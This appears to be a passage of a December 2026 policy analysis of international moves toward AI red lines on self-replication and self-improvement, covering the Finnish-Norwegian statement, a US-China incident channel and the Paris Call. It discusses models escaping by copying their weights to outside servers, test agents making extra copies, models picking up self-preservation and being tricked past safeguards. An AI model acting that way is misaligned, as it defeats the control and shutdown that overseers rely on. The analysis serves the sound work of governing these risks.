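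At the launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Nine more countries signed shortly afterwards, bringing the total to 29 countries, but the United States and China had still not signed by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting is one way*.

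The clause on convening states is important because it could bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold in a laboratory, even if nobody has been hurt. None of the American state laws provides for this. But the leaders did not specify any thresholds or mention replication or self-improvement. They also left open who would decide that a developer had crossed a threshold, who would have to tell the institution, how soon states would meet and whether they could do more than talk.

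Suppose the institution had existed on November 10, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. States would have had to meet if each developer's threshold counted, but probably not if the institution had adopted OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Anthropic had based its finding partly on forecasts and had kept much of the evidence confidential, so ministers would have needed inspectors with access to its records to judge how serious the matter was. If ministers took four weeks to assemble, a developer working at the pace in OpenAI's example could have built another model generation by the time they met. Work could have continued throughout, because the clause does not require a developer to stop while states confer.

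Even a slow meeting would be better than governments learning about a crossing from a company's share prospectus. They could use it to demand information and coordinate measures such as export restrictions. For an escaped model, the institution would be most useful if it kept a list of officials in each country who could act within hours, without waiting for ministers to meet.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is more ambitious than the statement, which proposes only that UN members explore the idea. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement. Days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*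 (2026). On September 24, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect issued a separate civil society statement on self-improvement.

Stubb and Støre held a follow-up meeting by video on October 28. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested afterwards that interested countries start with a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI incidents. He wanted it to include near misses, as in aviation, where investigators study them to prevent accidents. Though modest, the programme would cover a case that the American state laws mostly miss, in which a model copies itself to outside servers but has not yet hurt anyone. Its value would depend on whether developers in the United States and China contributed reports, since their governments had not signed the statement.

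### The US-China incident channel

The two missing governments, the United States and China, had held their first dialogue on AI by September 24, while President Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Before his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

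At the summit, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit but says analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

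The channel would matter most after an escape. If an American model copied itself to rented servers in China, American officials could alert their Chinese counterparts, who could have the servers disconnected. Without a warning, Chinese officials might mistake the model's activity for an American cyberattack.

However, the White House did not say when the channel would open, and the governments have not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Sharing information is especially awkward because, to get help, American officials would have to tell their main rival where to find the weights of a leading American model. They might prefer to say nothing and hope to deal with the copy by other means. An agreement made in advance could reduce this problem,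 for example by requiring the host country to wipe the servers in the presence of observers, but neither side could be certain that the other had not kept a copy.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for Trump but finds no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

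The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The understanding extends a 2024 agreement between the two countries that humans should control decisions on nuclear weapons. Both cover military uses of AI, so neither would apply to a company whose model copied itself or built its successor.

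### The Paris Call

Another coalition formed on November 9, when French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, researchers and company executives by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration. Bessent and representatives of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part in the talks, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* does not list their countries among the signatories.

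Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) stresses the urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting and verification. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They also acknowledge the Finnish-Norwegian statement and a September 23 UN Security Council meeting on AI as part of the groundwork.

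Unlike the September statement, the Paris Call has developers among its signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. Google and Meta had not signed.

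The promise to shut systems down is the most concrete response in any of these autumn agreements. Shutdown suits a model that misbehaves on its developer's own servers, but not an escaped copy or a model that is following instructions to help build its successor.

The French announcement sets no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. That seems right, although the promised independent testing could still give governments evidence they would need for a stronger agreement.

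### Rivalry between states

The most obvious obstacle to a treaty is competition between the countries with the most advanced AI. When the Global Call began, Transformer wrote that it was unlikely to change policy much, largely because of American opposition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had said that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or reflected the influence of Chinese companies.

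The campaign replies that rivals have agreed on dangerous technology before. Cold War rivals signed both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Biological Weapons Convention also shows the risk of signing without verification, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

The campaign also points to the Mine Ban Treaty, which a group of smaller powers and civil society organisations achieved without the largest military powers. Canada invited countries to negotiate in October 1996, and the treaty was signed about 14 months later, in December 1997. That speed is encouraging, but a country that gives up its own landmines makes people safer even if its neighbours keep theirs, whereas Norway and Kenya have no frontier developers to restrain. Their agreement would affect self-improvement mainly through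 trade measures against companies elsewhere.

Rivalry between the United States and China is a much weaker objection to an agreement on self-replication than to one on self-improvement. Neither country gains anything when a model escapes from everyone's control, and either could suffer the damage. They might therefore agree to warn each other and remove copies for the same reason they agreed on nuclear weapons, which is that they would give up little by doing so. But faster AI research is the main thing they are competing for. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China threatened countermeasures. The campaign's example prohibits both capabilities together, but negotiators would probably make faster progress by handling them separately.

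### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Supporters of red lines concede much of this objection. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that a system will not cross a given line. Nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough to make such a claim with high confidence. The models also learn by imitating people, so they can pick up undesirable behaviour such as acting to preserve themselves. Users can trick them into ignoring their safeguards, so a low error rate in ordinary use is not enough proof.

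Supporters answer that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, not on what developers can currently achieve. Like developers of nuclear plants, AI developers who cannot meet the standard would have to find new designs.

This position is coherent, but a government that applied it strictly might have to keep most current models off the market, and the companies would lobby hard against it. The requirement may be easier to meet for replication, because a developer might be able to show that a model cannot reach its own weights, whatever it tries to do, without explaining how the model thinks. After OpenAI's experience with sandboxes in 2026, such a case would need much better evidence than developers have had so far, and it could never cover models with downloadable weights.

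Verifying a limit on self-improvement would be even harder. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly, even with the company's internal data, and an international inspector would probably get less access than METR, an American nonprofit working by invitation. Inspectors could more easily verify that a large training run had stopped, because they would need to see little more than the data centre's activity. A treaty might therefore work better if its trigger halted large training runs than if it required states to agree on exactly how much AI had contributed to research.

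### Whether it is too early or too slow

Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that drawing a line too early would hold back useful work. In the same article, supporters of red lines respond by proposing that experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

This looks manageable for replication. It is clearly acceptable for an agent to start extra copies on its developer's servers because its task requires them, and clearly unacceptable for it to copy itself to a hacked computer. The agents in the Shanghai tests, which made more copies than their jobs needed, would fall between these cases, and negotiators could settle such cases one at a time.

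For self-improvement, the grey area covers most of what leading developers now do. It ranges from a researcher checking every line a model writes to a model designing and training its successor without human involvement. Experts might be able to narrow this area, but every new boundary would affect how companies work today.

The campaign argues that governments should act early because they will have fewer options later. It cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which forecasters' median estimate was that AI systems would be able to replicate and spread on the internet by themselves in 2027. If that is roughly right, negotiators who wait until everyone agrees on the danger may have to deal with AI systems that are already spreading.

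Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking now. He expects executives' irresponsible conduct would soon end if they faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

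Governments can enforce existing law while still pursuing a treaty, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that existing law has some force. Spielkamp's approach would also be a good response to a model that escaped by hacking. But existing law does little about a company that automates its own research without breaking into anything, and a new international rule would add the most there.

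### The deadline in December 2026

The campaign had also published a list of steps that governments might take toward meeting its main demand. The table compares some of these steps with what happened.

| Proposed step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February | The campaign held a workshop during the summit, but its July summary of progress mentions no endorsement |
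| The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July leads to a set of clear, verifiable red lines | In September, leaders were still referring to thresholds that they had not defined |
| A coalition of willing countries promotes red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | Coalitions formed around the Finnish-Norwegian statement and the Paris Call, but neither adopted specific red lines on replication or self-improvement |
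| By the end of the year, a UN General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or ministers launch talks on a binding treaty | Neither appears to have happened |

The last step is much less ambitious than the campaign's headline demand, because a resolution that invited negotiations in December 2026 could not have produced working enforcement that same month. Even under the list's steps, governments were likely to achieve at most a start to negotiations by the deadline, and they have not clearly managed that. The Finnish-Norwegian statement comes closest, but it is about exploring an institution, not yet negotiating one.

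With less than four weeks left, an operational agreement by December 31 is effectively out of reach. The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami in December and could announce talks there. Trump and Xi could also explain what their joint guardrails are. Either would be a real advance, but countries would still have to negotiate the rules, turn them into domestic law and set up a body to check compliance.

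Work will continue into 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the country's G20 presidency that year, according to Libnanews. The December 31 deadline still applies to the companies that signed the White House accord. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that they must have the promised internal teams and outside auditors in place by then and agree on minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31.
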